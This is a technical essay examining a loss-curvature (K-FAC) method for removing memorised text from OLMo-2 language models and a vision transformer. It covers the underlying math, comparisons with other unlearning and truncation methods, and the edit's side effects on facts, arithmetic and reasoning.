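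Both studies measure curvature with respect to the input, whereas K-FAC measures it with respect to the weights. Merullo and colleagues regard this difference as unimportant for their argument. The two measures are related but not equivalent, as a single layer $s=Wa$ shows. Let $H_s$ be the matrix of second derivatives of one example's loss with respect to the layer's output $s$. The curvature with respect to the activations $a$ is $W^\top H_s W$, and the curvature with respect to the weights $W$ is $H_s\otimes aa^\top$. Both contain $H_s$, so an example that is sharp in one sense will tend to be sharp in the other. But curvature with respect to the input does not identify any direction in the weights, so these studies cannot show where in a weight matrix the sharpness lies.

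Measured curvature also depends on the stage of training. Garg and colleagues averaged over training because the curvature around training images rose at first and then fell. Once the network is very confident, small changes to an image barely change its probabilities. The Fisher matrix behaves similarly, because tokens predicted with near certainty have tiny gradients on average. A passage that a finished model recites with near certainty may therefore contribute little curvature even before any averaging. It could still be fragile, because a larger weight change can break the recitation even when the second-order estimate predicts little harm.

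### How averaging flattens rarely used directions

If one example in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 along some direction in the weights, and the other examples do not depend on that direction, the average curvature along it is $100/10{,}000=0.01$. A second direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average curvature of 1. The first direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the second for the one example that depends on it, but 100 times flatter in the average.

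Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) give the general argument in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. The Fisher matrix is an average of one matrix per example, $F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x F_x$, so curvature adds up along directions that many examples share. If each memorised example has its own direction, roughly at right angles to the others, averaging reduces the curvature along that direction to about $1/N$ of its value for that example alone.

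Merullo and colleagues give the same explanation but write that the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel in the average". Nothing cancels in a Fisher matrix. The curvature of one example along a direction $u$ is an average of squares,

$$u^\top F_x u=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[(u^\top\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x))^2\right]\ge 0 ,$$

so another example can add to it but cannot subtract from it. Gradients with opposite signs cancel when one averages the gradients themselves, but their squares do not. Averaging dilutes the curvature of a memorised example, and the diluted amounts can still be large in total. If all 10,000 examples had private directions with a curvature of 100, each direction would average 0.01, but together they would contribute 100. The shared direction would contribute 1. Rare directions can therefore be flat one by one and still hold most of the curvature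 mass.

K-FAC's separate averages dilute rare content a second time, lowering the 0.01 to 0.000001 if the rare example has its own input and output directions. This moves memorised text further towards the flat end of the spectrum, but the shift is an approximation error and doesn't reflect how the network stores text.

Recited text is often less rare than the example assumes. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a study of the Pythia models, distinguishes the recitation of duplicated sequences from the recollection of rare ones. It finds that duplicated sequences need their many copies because conflicting influences from other training data cause the model to forget them. Duplication weakens the dilution in proportion to the number of copies. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in 100 would average 1, the same as the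 shared direction. But 1,000 copies of a passage among a billion documents are still only one document in a million, so duplication alone rarely makes a passage common. A more serious exception would arise if a model used the same direction to recite thousands of different passages, because their contributions would add up and the direction could rank high.

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where Merullo and colleagues did the work, describes a flat direction as one that affects the loss on very few examples, but a direction can also be flat because it affects the loss weakly on many. An average curvature of 0.01 can come from a curvature of 100 on one example in 10,000, or from a curvature of 0.01 on every example. A direction that no example uses has an average of zero and ranks even lower. The average alone therefore cannot distinguish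 rarely used directions from weakly used or unused ones at the flat end of the spectrum.

### Collecting the factors and comparing activations

To estimate the average curvature for OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of its training mixtures through the model, in roughly 39,000 sequences of 512 tokens. At every position except the last, they recorded the activations entering the gate, up and down matrices of the MLPs. They took the loss gradients at the matrices' outputs from the backward pass. They then averaged over positions, as in K-FAC-expand, to obtain $A$ and $G$ for each matrix.

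They then compared how strongly memorised and clean (non-memorised) text activates different parts of the spectrum. For a component $C=uv^\top$, the activation ratio is

$$\frac{\lVert Cx_{\text{mem}}\rVert}{\lVert Cx_{\text{clean}}\rVert}=\frac{|v^\top x_{\text{mem}}|}{|v^\top x_{\text{clean}}|},$$

where $x_{\text{mem}}$ and $x_{\text{clean}}$ are activations from the two kinds of text. The output eigenvector $u$ drops out because it has length 1 and multiplies both the top and the bottom. A ratio of 1.2 means that memorised text activates the component 20 percent more strongly than clean text does.

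The measurement therefore uses only the eigenvectors of the input factor. Merullo and colleagues still sorted them into bands, from the top 10 percent to the bottom half, by the full curvature $\lambda\mu$. The output factor adds less to this order than one might expect. Each input eigenvector $v_j$ forms a component with every output eigenvector, and the curvatures of those components add up to

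$$\sum_i\lambda_i\mu_j=\mu_j\sum_i\lambda_i .$$

The last sum is the same for every $v_j$, so ranking the input eigenvectors by total curvature gives the same order as ranking them by $\mu$ alone. $\mu_j$ is the mean squared activation of the sampled text along $v_j$, so the experiment largely tests whether memorised text has relatively large activations in directions where those of ordinary text are small.

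### The pattern in text and images

At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the bottom half of the eigenvectors responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorised text than to clean text, while the top tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to clean text. In the bands between, the preference for clean text weakened with each step down the spectrum. These differences are moderate, and both kinds of text activate both ends of the spectrum, so the result does not reveal a separate compartment for memorised text.

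The difference could also come from the kind of text that models memorise. Merullo and colleagues give examples such as lists of HTML tags, tables of Spanish verbs and verses from the Bible. Such text may activate unusual directions whether or not the model has memorised it, because the top eigenvectors fit the bulk of the sample. A fair control would be clean text of the same kinds, such as a newly written list of tags.

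An experiment on images avoids this problem. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after giving random labels to a randomly chosen 10 percent of the training images. The memorised images, which are the ones with random labels, therefore look like the clean images as a group. The model's accuracy on new images was 68.7 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for one trained without random labels. They collected the factors from 10,000 training images, using only the position that feeds the classifier. In the last layer, the top tenth of the eigenvectors responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorised ones. Because the two groups look alike, this gap must have arisen from how the network learned to process them.

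Wrong labels may not always sort by curvature in this way. In the first layer of a smaller image network, Bernstein and colleagues found that mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed to the Fisher matrix in a constant ratio across the spectrum. This does not directly conflict with the earlier result, which measured activations in a different layer rather than contributions to curvature.

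Merullo and colleagues also tried the singular vectors of each weight matrix in place of the eigenvectors. A singular value decomposition needs no data. It writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In the language model, the singular vectors separated the two kinds of text in the last layer and, for the gate matrix only, around layer 20. In the last layer, the top tenth responded 26 percent more to memorised text, the opposite of the pattern for eigenvectors in layer 22. The difference did not change steadily from one band to the next, and in the vision transformer the singular vectors showed no comparable separation.

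The eigenvectors clearly did better, but this comparison does not show how much curvature itself contributes. The eigenvectors of $A$ are the principal components of the activations, computed without subtracting the mean, and they require no gradients. The comparison therefore shows that directions taken from data separate memorised text better than directions taken from the weights. Testing whether the gradients help would require comparing the full curvature order with an order based on activations alone.

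The separation also depends on how the network was trained. Merullo and colleagues trained further vision transformers that differed only in weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. As they raised it from 0.05 to 0.6, the eigenvector bands tended to separate more sharply, with a large jump at around 0.3, the value in the standard recipe. The singular vectors also separated somewhat more, but less distinctly. Weight decay may sharpen the separation by removing weight from directions that do little to reduce the loss, leaving shared features concentrated in fewer directions. A weaker separation in another model could therefore reflect its training recipe, and would not by itself mean that the model has memorised less.

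### Activations do not show where text is stored

The weight matrix $W$ does not appear in the activation ratio at all. Written in terms of curvature components, the output of the layer is

$$Wa=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top W v_j)\,(v_j^\top a)\,u_i .$$

The ratio measures $v_j^\top a$, the matrix's input along $v_j$. The coefficient $u_i^\top W v_j$ determines how strongly that input contributes to the output along $u_i$. If the coefficients for some $v_j$ are close to zero, memorised text can activate that direction strongly with almost no effect on the output. Alternatively, an earlier layer might already have retrieved the passage, and layer 22 would then only receive the resulting unusual activations.

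A correlation like this also can't show that recitation needs the flat components. Testing that requires removing them and measuring what the model can still recite, as Merullo and colleagues later did. They acknowledge that uncommon directions might carry precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised content. They also warn that numerical errors in the smallest eigenvalues may affect analyses other than the edit.

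### Curvature and copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, show a similar gap between overall behaviour and behaviour on a single example. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on sets of 128 to 10,240 images. They tracked the curvature of the loss with respect to the image and had each model generate 10,000 images during training. They counted a generated image as memorised if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

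The average curvature over the training images rose with the share of memorised output, but it began rising while that share was still flat, so the rise alone did not mark the onset. On a set of faces, the point where curvature for training and held-out images diverged was a better signal. The loss on held-out ImageNet images kept falling throughout, so it could not be used as a warning. These results are consistent with the dilution argument, because Sule and colleagues averaged one overall curvature value per image, regardless of whether different images were sharp in the same direction, so rare directions did not fade from their average.

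The measure was much weaker for individual images. When memorisation began, copied images had higher curvature than images the model had not copied. Once memorisation was heavy, the model reproduced every training image, some far more often than others, and an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it. Sule and colleagues note that their evidence comes from only two datasets, and that the relative gap between training and held-out curvature peaks only when memorisation is already high.

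High curvature can also occur without memorisation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, give the example of a prompt that asks for a black background. The background pixels hardly vary between outputs, so the model's probability distribution is sharply curved there even though the model has copied nothing. They therefore subtract the curvature of a model that fits the data less closely, either the same model without the prompt or a less-trained version of it. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, the remaining curvature located copied regions better than an earlier method based on attention. *TACO* (2026) combines these differences over several generation steps, because curvature rises steeply near the end for memorised samples and only mildly for others.

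A comparable control for the language-model result would measure the activation ratios earlier in training, before the model had memorised the passages. If the ratios were already as large then, they would reflect the type of text rather than its memorisation.

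## Suppressing recitation by removing low-curvature weight components

Merullo and colleagues tested whether recitation depends on the flat directions by deleting the flat components from a few weight matrices, without retraining, and measuring how many memorised passages the model could still produce.

### How the edit works

The edit takes one weight matrix $W$ at a time. If the columns of $U_G$ and $U_A$ hold the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ and $v_j$ of $A$, then

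$$C=U_G^\top W U_A,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j .$$

The coefficient $C_{ij}$ is the amount of the component $u_iv_j^\top$ that $W$ contains. This step is only a rotation, so it loses no information.

The next step ranks the pairs of eigenvectors. Pair $(i,j)$ has a curvature mass of $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and the masses of all pairs add up to $(\sum_i\lambda_i)(\sum_j\mu_j)$. Starting from the largest mass, the procedure keeps pairs until they hold at least a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the total. It then sets every other coefficient to zero and rotates back:

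$$W_{\text{edited}}=U_G\,(C\odot M)\,U_A^\top=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top .$$

The mask $M$ has a 1 for each pair kept and a 0 for each pair removed, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

For a small example, let $\lambda=(4,1)$ and $\mu=(3,0.5)$, and let the coefficients be

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Component | Curvature mass $\lambda\mu$ | Coefficient $C$ | Estimated cost of removal $\tfrac12\lambda\mu C^2$ |
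|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1v_1^\top$ | 12 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| $u_2v_1^\top$ | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $u_1v_2^\top$ | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| $u_2v_2^\top$ | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

The first component holds 69 percent of the total mass of 17.5, so $\rho=0.6$ keeps that component alone. With $\rho=0.85$ the procedure also keeps $u_2v_1^\top$, which brings the share to 86 percent. If the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, then $W=C$, and the input $(1,1)$ gives the output $(1.2,\,3)$ before the edit. After the edit, it gives $(0.2,\,0)$ with $\rho=0.6$ and $(0.2,\,1)$ with $\rho=0.85$.

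The fraction $\rho$ specifies how much mass to keep, which is a poor guide to how many components survive. If the steepest 1 percent of components held 60 percent of the mass, setting $\rho=0.6$ would delete the other 99 percent. Mass can easily be this concentrated because $A$ includes the average activation. A layer whose activations have a large mean has one very large $\mu$, and pairs that use the corresponding direction can account for most of the retained mass.

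Merullo and colleagues write that their edited matrices keep full rank, meaning that they lose no input or output directions except those their shape already rules out. The procedure does not guarantee this. In the example, both settings leave a matrix of rank one, because every surviving component depends on the input only along $v_1$, and the layer no longer responds to $v_2$. Whether a real matrix keeps full rank depends on $\rho$ and on how fast its eigenvalues fall.

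### Curvature is not the cost of removal

The ranking ignores $W$. Any two matrices with the same factors would get the same mask, whatever their coefficients. But deleting a component changes the weights by $-C_{ij}u_iv_j^\top$, so K-FAC's estimate of the resulting increase in loss is

$$\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2 .$$

This is the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage, computed along the eigenvectors instead of for single weights. The last column of the table shows how much it can differ from the curvature mass. With $\rho=0.6$, the curvature rule keeps the component whose removal would increase the loss least and deletes the other three, for a total estimated increase of 3.5. Keeping only $u_2v_1^\top$ would have given an increase of 2.24.

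*EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) had already used this score to shrink image classifiers. It rotated each layer into the same eigenvectors and computed $\lambda\mu C^2$ for every pair, but then summed the scores for each eigenvector and deleted the eigenvectors with the lowest sums. Deleting whole eigenvectors turns a layer into a narrow bottleneck that needs less computation, whereas zeroing scattered pairs saves none once the matrix is back in its usual form. *EigenDamage* also retrained the network afterwards. In the small example, $u_1$ has the lowest of the four sums, 1.24, so this method would delete $u_1$ first, including the component that the curvature rule ranks highest.

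The evidence that this score predicts damage is good for small image networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues removed 80 percent of the weights of the network VGG19 with a negligible rise in training loss, even before retraining. Methods that pruned in the original coordinates raised the loss to about that of uniform guessing. On the harder CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' network reached 65.2 percent accuracy after 90 percent pruning and retraining, compared with 60.7 percent for the best other method and 73.3 percent for the unpruned network. They warn that the second-order estimate becomes inaccurate when a lot is pruned at once, and recommend pruning in several rounds. Merullo and colleagues cut up to 40 percent of the curvature mass from six matrices in a single step, so the estimate may predict the damage from their edit poorly.

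Compression aims to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, so it should use the loss-increase score, but suppressing recitation has a different aim. A large coefficient on a flat component means that the model responds strongly to an input that ordinary text rarely contains, as one would expect of a rarely used memory. Weight decay also pulls unused coefficients towards zero, so a large one suggests that some training text kept it there. The loss-increase score is proportional to $C^2$, so ranking by it tends to keep such components. In the example, the curvature rule deletes $u_2v_2^\top$ first, even though it has the largest coefficient, while the loss-increase rule would delete it only after $u_1v_1^\top$.

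Because K-FAC underestimates the curvature of rare content, the edit is also more likely to delete that content. But a large coefficient on a flat component could reflect a rare, useful skill just as easily as memorised text. Neither score distinguishes these cases, because neither contains information about which text the model has memorised. Using the curvature rule therefore means accepting more expected harm per deleted component, in the hope that the harm falls mainly on recitation. Testing whether it does requires an experiment that compares edits with equal overall damage.

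In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public reproduction, the Hugging Face user omrifahn proposes such a comparison and provides code for ranking components by either $\lambda\mu$ or $\lambda\mu|C|^2$. The readme's results table is headed "Expected Results" and repeats rounded figures from the original paper, and the instructions list only target numbers, so neither file gives a measurement. The choice of layers to edit in the instructions is also a guess, and the checkpoint they name, OLMo-1B-0724, is not the OLMo-2 model used in the original experiment.

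The plan is also weak because it applies the 60 percent threshold to both scores. Under the second score, the threshold is 60 percent of the total estimated loss instead of the curvature mass. In the small example, the second score would keep two components where the curvature rule keeps one. A fair test would tune each rule to the same rise in loss on ordinary text and then compare how much recitation remains.

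### The test on OLMo-2 7B

Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60 percent of the curvature mass in each matrix. Because the 60 percent is measured separately for each matrix, the edit does not require K-FAC's scale to be consistent between layers.

Merullo and colleagues tested recitation on two sets. For the first, they collected 1,000 memorised sequences with 48-token suffixes from Dolma, a collection of training text for the OLMo models. They removed near-duplicates, then used half of the remaining sequences to tune the methods and half to test them. (Goodfire's explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, instead describes the Dolma test set as text that both methods had trained on.) The second set, used only for testing, held 512 historical quotations that the model could complete, with the last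 eight tokens of each as the suffix.

To measure the side effects, they computed perplexity on 10,000 documents from the Pile, another large text collection. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 19 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

They compared the edit with two others. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask that switches off single weights. The training objective rewards raising the loss on a forget set of memorised sequences and penalises choosing weights that matter for other text. Because the mask is binary, it has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through as if the mask were continuous.

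BalancedSubnet was a strong method to compare against. Sakarvadia and colleagues had tested it against 16 other methods on small models with artificial sequences planted in their training data. Some of these sequences were backdoors, in which a trigger always produces the same continuation. In a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia, BalancedSubnet cut recitation of the backdoors from 100 percent to zero but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. The ten other unlearning methods all left recitation at 93 percent or higher. Two kinds of fine-tuning removed the backdoors entirely or almost entirely without raising perplexity, but took about four times as long as BalancedSubnet.

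One of the failed methods also used curvature. It estimated the Hessian to find the weights most critical to the memorised sequences and deleted them, but the backdoors remained fully intact. Unlike the K-FAC edit, it measured curvature on the memorised text itself and deleted individual weights with high curvature. Its failure still shows that second-order information alone is not enough to make an edit work.

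The other comparison was with truncated singular value decomposition, which deletes the parts of a matrix with the smallest singular values. Merullo and colleagues got the best results in the language model by editing only layer 21, with a pruning ratio of 50 percent for the gate matrix and 0.5 percent for the up and down matrices.

They tuned the three methods to similar perplexities. The table gives the percentage of sequences that the 7B model and a smaller OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights still recited. A loose match allows errors in up to a quarter of the suffix.

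| Model and edit | Dolma, exact | Dolma, loose | Quotations, exact | Quotations, loose | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.84 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.59 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 23.19 |
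| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8 | 7.2 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.53 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 5.0 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 25.41 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2 | 6.3 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 26.94 |

The K-FAC edit stopped nearly all exact recitation of the Dolma passages and most recitation of the quotations, which were not used for tuning. This is evidence that recitation depends on something the edit removed. The edit also raised perplexity by 20 percent, equivalent to an increase of 0.18 in average loss per token, and damaged arithmetic and factual recall.

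### What the language-model scores mean

The Dolma and quotation columns are hard to compare because the suffixes differ in length. If an edited model got each token right with a probability of 0.932, independently of the others, it would complete 3.4 percent of 48-token suffixes and 57 percent of 8-token suffixes. Errors are not really independent, but the calculation shows that the higher survival rate of quotations does not necessarily mean the K-FAC edit affected them less than Dolma passages. Comparisons between methods within a column are safer.

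On quotations, the K-FAC edit clearly beats BalancedSubnet. The average edit distance, as a fraction of the suffix length, also shows this. For BalancedSubnet it fell from 0.86 on Dolma to 0.18 on quotations, while for K-FAC it only fell from 0.70 to 0.63. However, BalancedSubnet is designed to remove the sequences in its forget set, which contained no quotations. The result shows that its mask did not transfer from one kind of memorised text to another. A user who wanted to remove those quotations would put them in the forget set.

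It is debatable whether removing memorised quotations is an improvement. Sakarvadia and colleagues count verbatim quotations among the things one may want a model to memorise, so they planted artificial sequences in their own tests. The K-FAC edit cannot exempt quotations, because no step in the procedure refers to particular text.

The perplexities differ more in the smaller model, where BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by 10 percent and K-FAC raised it by 14 percent. The K-FAC edit's advantage on quotations there came with more damage to ordinary text. At 7B, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more than K-FAC did.

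Perplexity also doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten tokens that each edited model ranked highest with the original model's top ten, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reordering the same ten tokens does not lower the score. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97 and K-FAC 0.91, although BalancedSubnet had the higher perplexity. BalancedSubnet's mask probably leaves most predictions alone and fails badly on a few, while the K-FAC edit shifts many predictions slightly.

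The sample outputs fit this explanation. After the BalancedSubnet edit, the 7B model answered many memorised prefixes by repeating the word "measure". It sometimes did the same on harmless prompts, including one that asked for the opposite of "up". The model with the K-FAC edit usually wrote something coherent. For example, when given a web page's line about saving an item, it continued with a different but plausible phrase.

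Some of the edited model's text stayed very close to the original. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, it added "London" after "Privet Drive", then continued with the original wording. In a memorised list of numbers, it reproduced the first part, then wrote 019, 029, 039 where the original had 018, 028, 038. It also still recited the start of the US Constitution's preamble, as it did after the other two edits. These are single examples, but K-FAC's loose scores on Dolma are more than twice its exact ones, which confirms that some near-copies survive the edit.

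### Results in the vision transformer

The image experiment tests more cleanly whether the edit removes memories, because a memorised image has a correct answer that the model can return to. Merullo and colleagues took the vision transformer they had trained with random labels on 10 percent of its images and edited the up and down matrices in the first and last of its 12 layers, keeping 75 percent of the curvature mass. For comparison, they applied singular value truncation to the same layers and kept 5 percent.

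| | Gives the memorised wrong label (%) | Gives the true label on those images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |
| Singular values | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |

After the edit, the model correctly classified two thirds of the images whose wrong labels it had memorised, which is close to its accuracy on new images. Damage alone would have replaced the wrong labels with other wrong labels, so the model must already have contained the features needed to recognise these images, and the memorised labels had been overriding those features. Accuracy on new images also rose, closing a little under half of the gap to the 77.2 percent achieved by a model trained without random labels.

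This is the best evidence in the study that low-curvature components hold memorised content, but it comes from an artificial case in which every memory is a mistake that conflicts with a general rule. When a language model recites a Bible verse, there is no better answer for it to give instead, and every edit to the language models raised their perplexity on ordinary text.

The image experiment also gives a clearer comparison between K-FAC and singular value truncation, because both methods edited the same layers and removed the wrong labels equally well. K-FAC recovered 7.6 percentage points more of the true labels and was 3.9 points more accurate on new images, so in this experiment the curvature data did help the edit preserve what the network needed.

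### Choosing layers with memorised examples

Merullo and colleagues compute the factors and the mask without labelled examples of memorised text, but they needed such examples to choose the layers and thresholds. They tried many settings and checked which ones stopped the model reciting known memorised sequences. They present the edit as needing no labels, in contrast to BalancedSubnet, but acknowledge in a footnote that they used them for this choice, as does Goodfire in its explainer. Both suggest that a better understanding might make the labels unnecessary.

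The search covered thresholds from 60 to 90 percent for each type of MLP matrix, applied to sets of one to three layers. A 32-layer model has 5,488 such sets, of which only some were tested. The best threshold was 60 percent, the strongest setting in that range, so the search may have missed the best trade-off.

A search like this can exaggerate a result if it is tuned and tested on the same examples. The Dolma split and the quotations left out of the search guard against that, and the drop from 99.9 to 16.1 percent on quotations is far too large to come from lucky tuning. The labels matter more for interpreting the result as evidence of localisation, because the matrices were chosen using recitation tests, and curvature was used only to select components within them. If curvature alone identified where memorised text is stored, one could apply the same rule to every layer, or choose the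 layers from the spectrum.

Such a choice may be possible, because in the vision transformer the edit worked best in the layers where the activation ratios had most strongly separated memorised from clean images. But computing those ratios requires knowing which images the model has memorised. Bernstein and colleagues found that the separation appears in only some layers even with exact Fisher matrices, so the need to choose layers is not just a side effect of the K-FAC approximation.

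### Truncation without curvature data

K-FAC and singular value truncation nearly tied at 7B, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that curvature is what locates memorised text. On Dolma, truncation left 3.0 percent of the passages intact and K-FAC left 3.4 percent, a difference of two passages out of 500. On quotations, K-FAC was ahead by about seven out of 512, which could easily be chance. Its lead was clearer on loose matches, at 23.8 percent against 30.4, but truncation had slightly lower perplexity.

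In the 1B model, the two methods again performed about equally on Dolma, where the test set had only 125 passages. The model still recited 27.7 percent of quotations after K-FAC editing and 39.6 percent after truncation. With about 650 quotations, the gap is too large to be sampling error, and K-FAC also had the lower perplexity. Using curvature therefore has a real advantage in the smaller model, but two models are too few to tell whether that advantage shrinks with size.

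Ignoring the loss has been a clear disadvantage in other work. Wang and colleagues' pruning method did much better in both accuracy and speed than a standard low-rank approximation, which keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals. But pruning only had to preserve accuracy, whereas an edit against recitation also has to remove the network's ability to recite.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular vectors may line up with the curvature. Training could have made each matrix most sensitive to the input directions that are most active in ordinary text. Its small singular values would then correspond to rarely active directions, and truncating them would remove roughly what the K-FAC edit removes, without needing any text. They did not test this alignment directly, for example by measuring how much of each singular vector lies in the flat part of the spectrum.

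A less favourable possibility is that exact recitation of a long passage is fragile. In the earlier calculation, a model that got each token right 93 percent of the time would fail on nearly all 48-token suffixes. Any edit that raised perplexity by a fifth might have the same effect, whichever weights it changed. BalancedSubnet's weak result on quotations is some evidence against this, because it raised perplexity even more, but its damage was concentrated on particular texts. A better control would delete random components, or add random noise to the same matrices, until perplexity reached about 22.8, and then count the passages the model could still recite.

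The language-model comparison also doesn't isolate the choice of directions. Each method was run at its own best setting, with the K-FAC edit changing six matrices in three layers and truncation changing mostly one matrix in another layer. The small example shows how much the setting can matter. Its matrix has singular values of about 2.45 and 0.25. Deleting the smaller one and applying the curvature rule with $\rho=0.85$ both leave a matrix of rank one, but the estimated increase in loss is 0.27 for the deletion and 2.0 for the curvature rule. With other numbers the order could reverse, because truncation can delete a small part of the matrix that lies in a direction of very high curvature. Isolating the contribution of curvature would require applying both methods to the same matrices, over a range of strengths, and comparing recitation at each level of perplexity.

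## What the removal does to facts, arithmetic and reasoning

A 20 percent rise in perplexity can come from slight harm to every ability or heavy harm to a few. To find out which, Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on a range of benchmarks and divided each score by the unedited model's score.

### Scores by type of task

Merullo and colleagues report that the edited model scored 95 to 106 percent of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that come with a source text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on facts it had to recall from its weights, 66 to 74 percent on mathematics, and 3 to 16 percent on memorised text. The table gives some of the scores in percent and compares them with those of BalancedSubnet, the trained mask over single weights.

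| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet | Share kept after K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 106 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 101 |
| TriviaQA, source supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 95 |
| Navigation | 70.8 | 62.4 | 66.4 | 88 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 | 83 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 | 74 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 | 68 |
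| GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 66 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 63 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 40 |

TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison, because one version of the test adds the relevant Wikipedia page to the prompt. The edited model kept 95 percent of its original score with the page and 83 percent without it. The edit therefore did little harm to the model's ability to understand a question and find the answer in a text, but more to its ability to produce the answer from its weights.

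The format of a test also matters. OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions with four possible answers, and Merullo and colleagues ran it with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. Without the fact, the removal lowered the score only from 80.4 to 80.0 percent. The science may be common knowledge, but a model may also recognise a correct answer among four options when it can no longer produce it unaided.

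MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions in 14 subjects. Scores fell most in mathematics, by 7.6 percentage points, followed by business (5.7), health (4.4), chemistry (4.2) and physics (3.7), while psychology rose by one point. Business, chemistry and physics questions often require calculation, so most of these drops fit a loss of arithmetic. The drop in health more likely reflects lost facts.

### Correct reasoning with a wrong sum

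One problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, shows the damage. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model has to find the total. Both before and after the edit, it correctly worked out, in the same words, that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and it wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. Before the edit it gave the correct total, 260, but after the edit it gave 220.

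Goodfire concludes in its explainer, from this and similar examples, that the lower mathematics scores come "largely from arithmetic errors". Merullo and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each kind, and they note that other answers differ more from the originals. But the multi-step arithmetic test supports the conclusion. Its problems have no story to interpret, and the edited model kept only 40 percent of the original score on them, compared with 66 to 74 percent for mathematics as a group.

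The removal also seems to harm bare sums more than sums inside a worked solution. The mathematics group contains GSM8K, MMLU-Pro mathematics and SimpleMath, a set of two-digit additions and subtractions that Merullo and colleagues generated. The first two account for the lower end of the group's range, so the model kept about 74 percent of its score on SimpleMath. If each step of a word problem failed independently at the same rate, the model would keep about $0.74^3$, or 41 percent, of its score on three-step problems. It kept 66 percent on GSM8K, so either the sums there are easier or the surrounding text helps the model calculate.

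### How well reasoning survived

The evidence that logical reasoning survived is weaker than the range of 95 to 106 percent suggests. Several of the logic tests come from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including a group of tasks that ask the model to track objects as people swap them. With three, five and seven objects, the unedited model scored 34.8, 20.4 and 15.2 percent. Guessing would give about 33, 20 and 14 percent, so the model had almost no ability to lose. The logical deduction tasks are more informative because the unedited model scored well above chance on them. The edited model gained 4.4 points with three objects, stayed level with five and lost 2.4 points with seven.

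The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance. Merullo and colleagues illustrate it with the expression "False or not (True) and False", whose value is False. The unedited model answered True. The edited model answered False, but this does not show better reasoning, because it made the same mistake of evaluating "False or not (True)" as True. It reached the right answer only because it then joined the parts with "and" where it should have used "or".

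Navigation is the clearest exception to the reported order. The task describes a series of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. The score fell by 8.4 points, which is about 40 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, since guessing gives 50 percent. Merullo and colleagues' main chart shows a subset of the benchmarks, and navigation appears only in their full results. Navigation may still fit the arithmetic result, because solving these problems means adding up steps. Object counting, which fell by 22.8 points, also mixes reading with addition.

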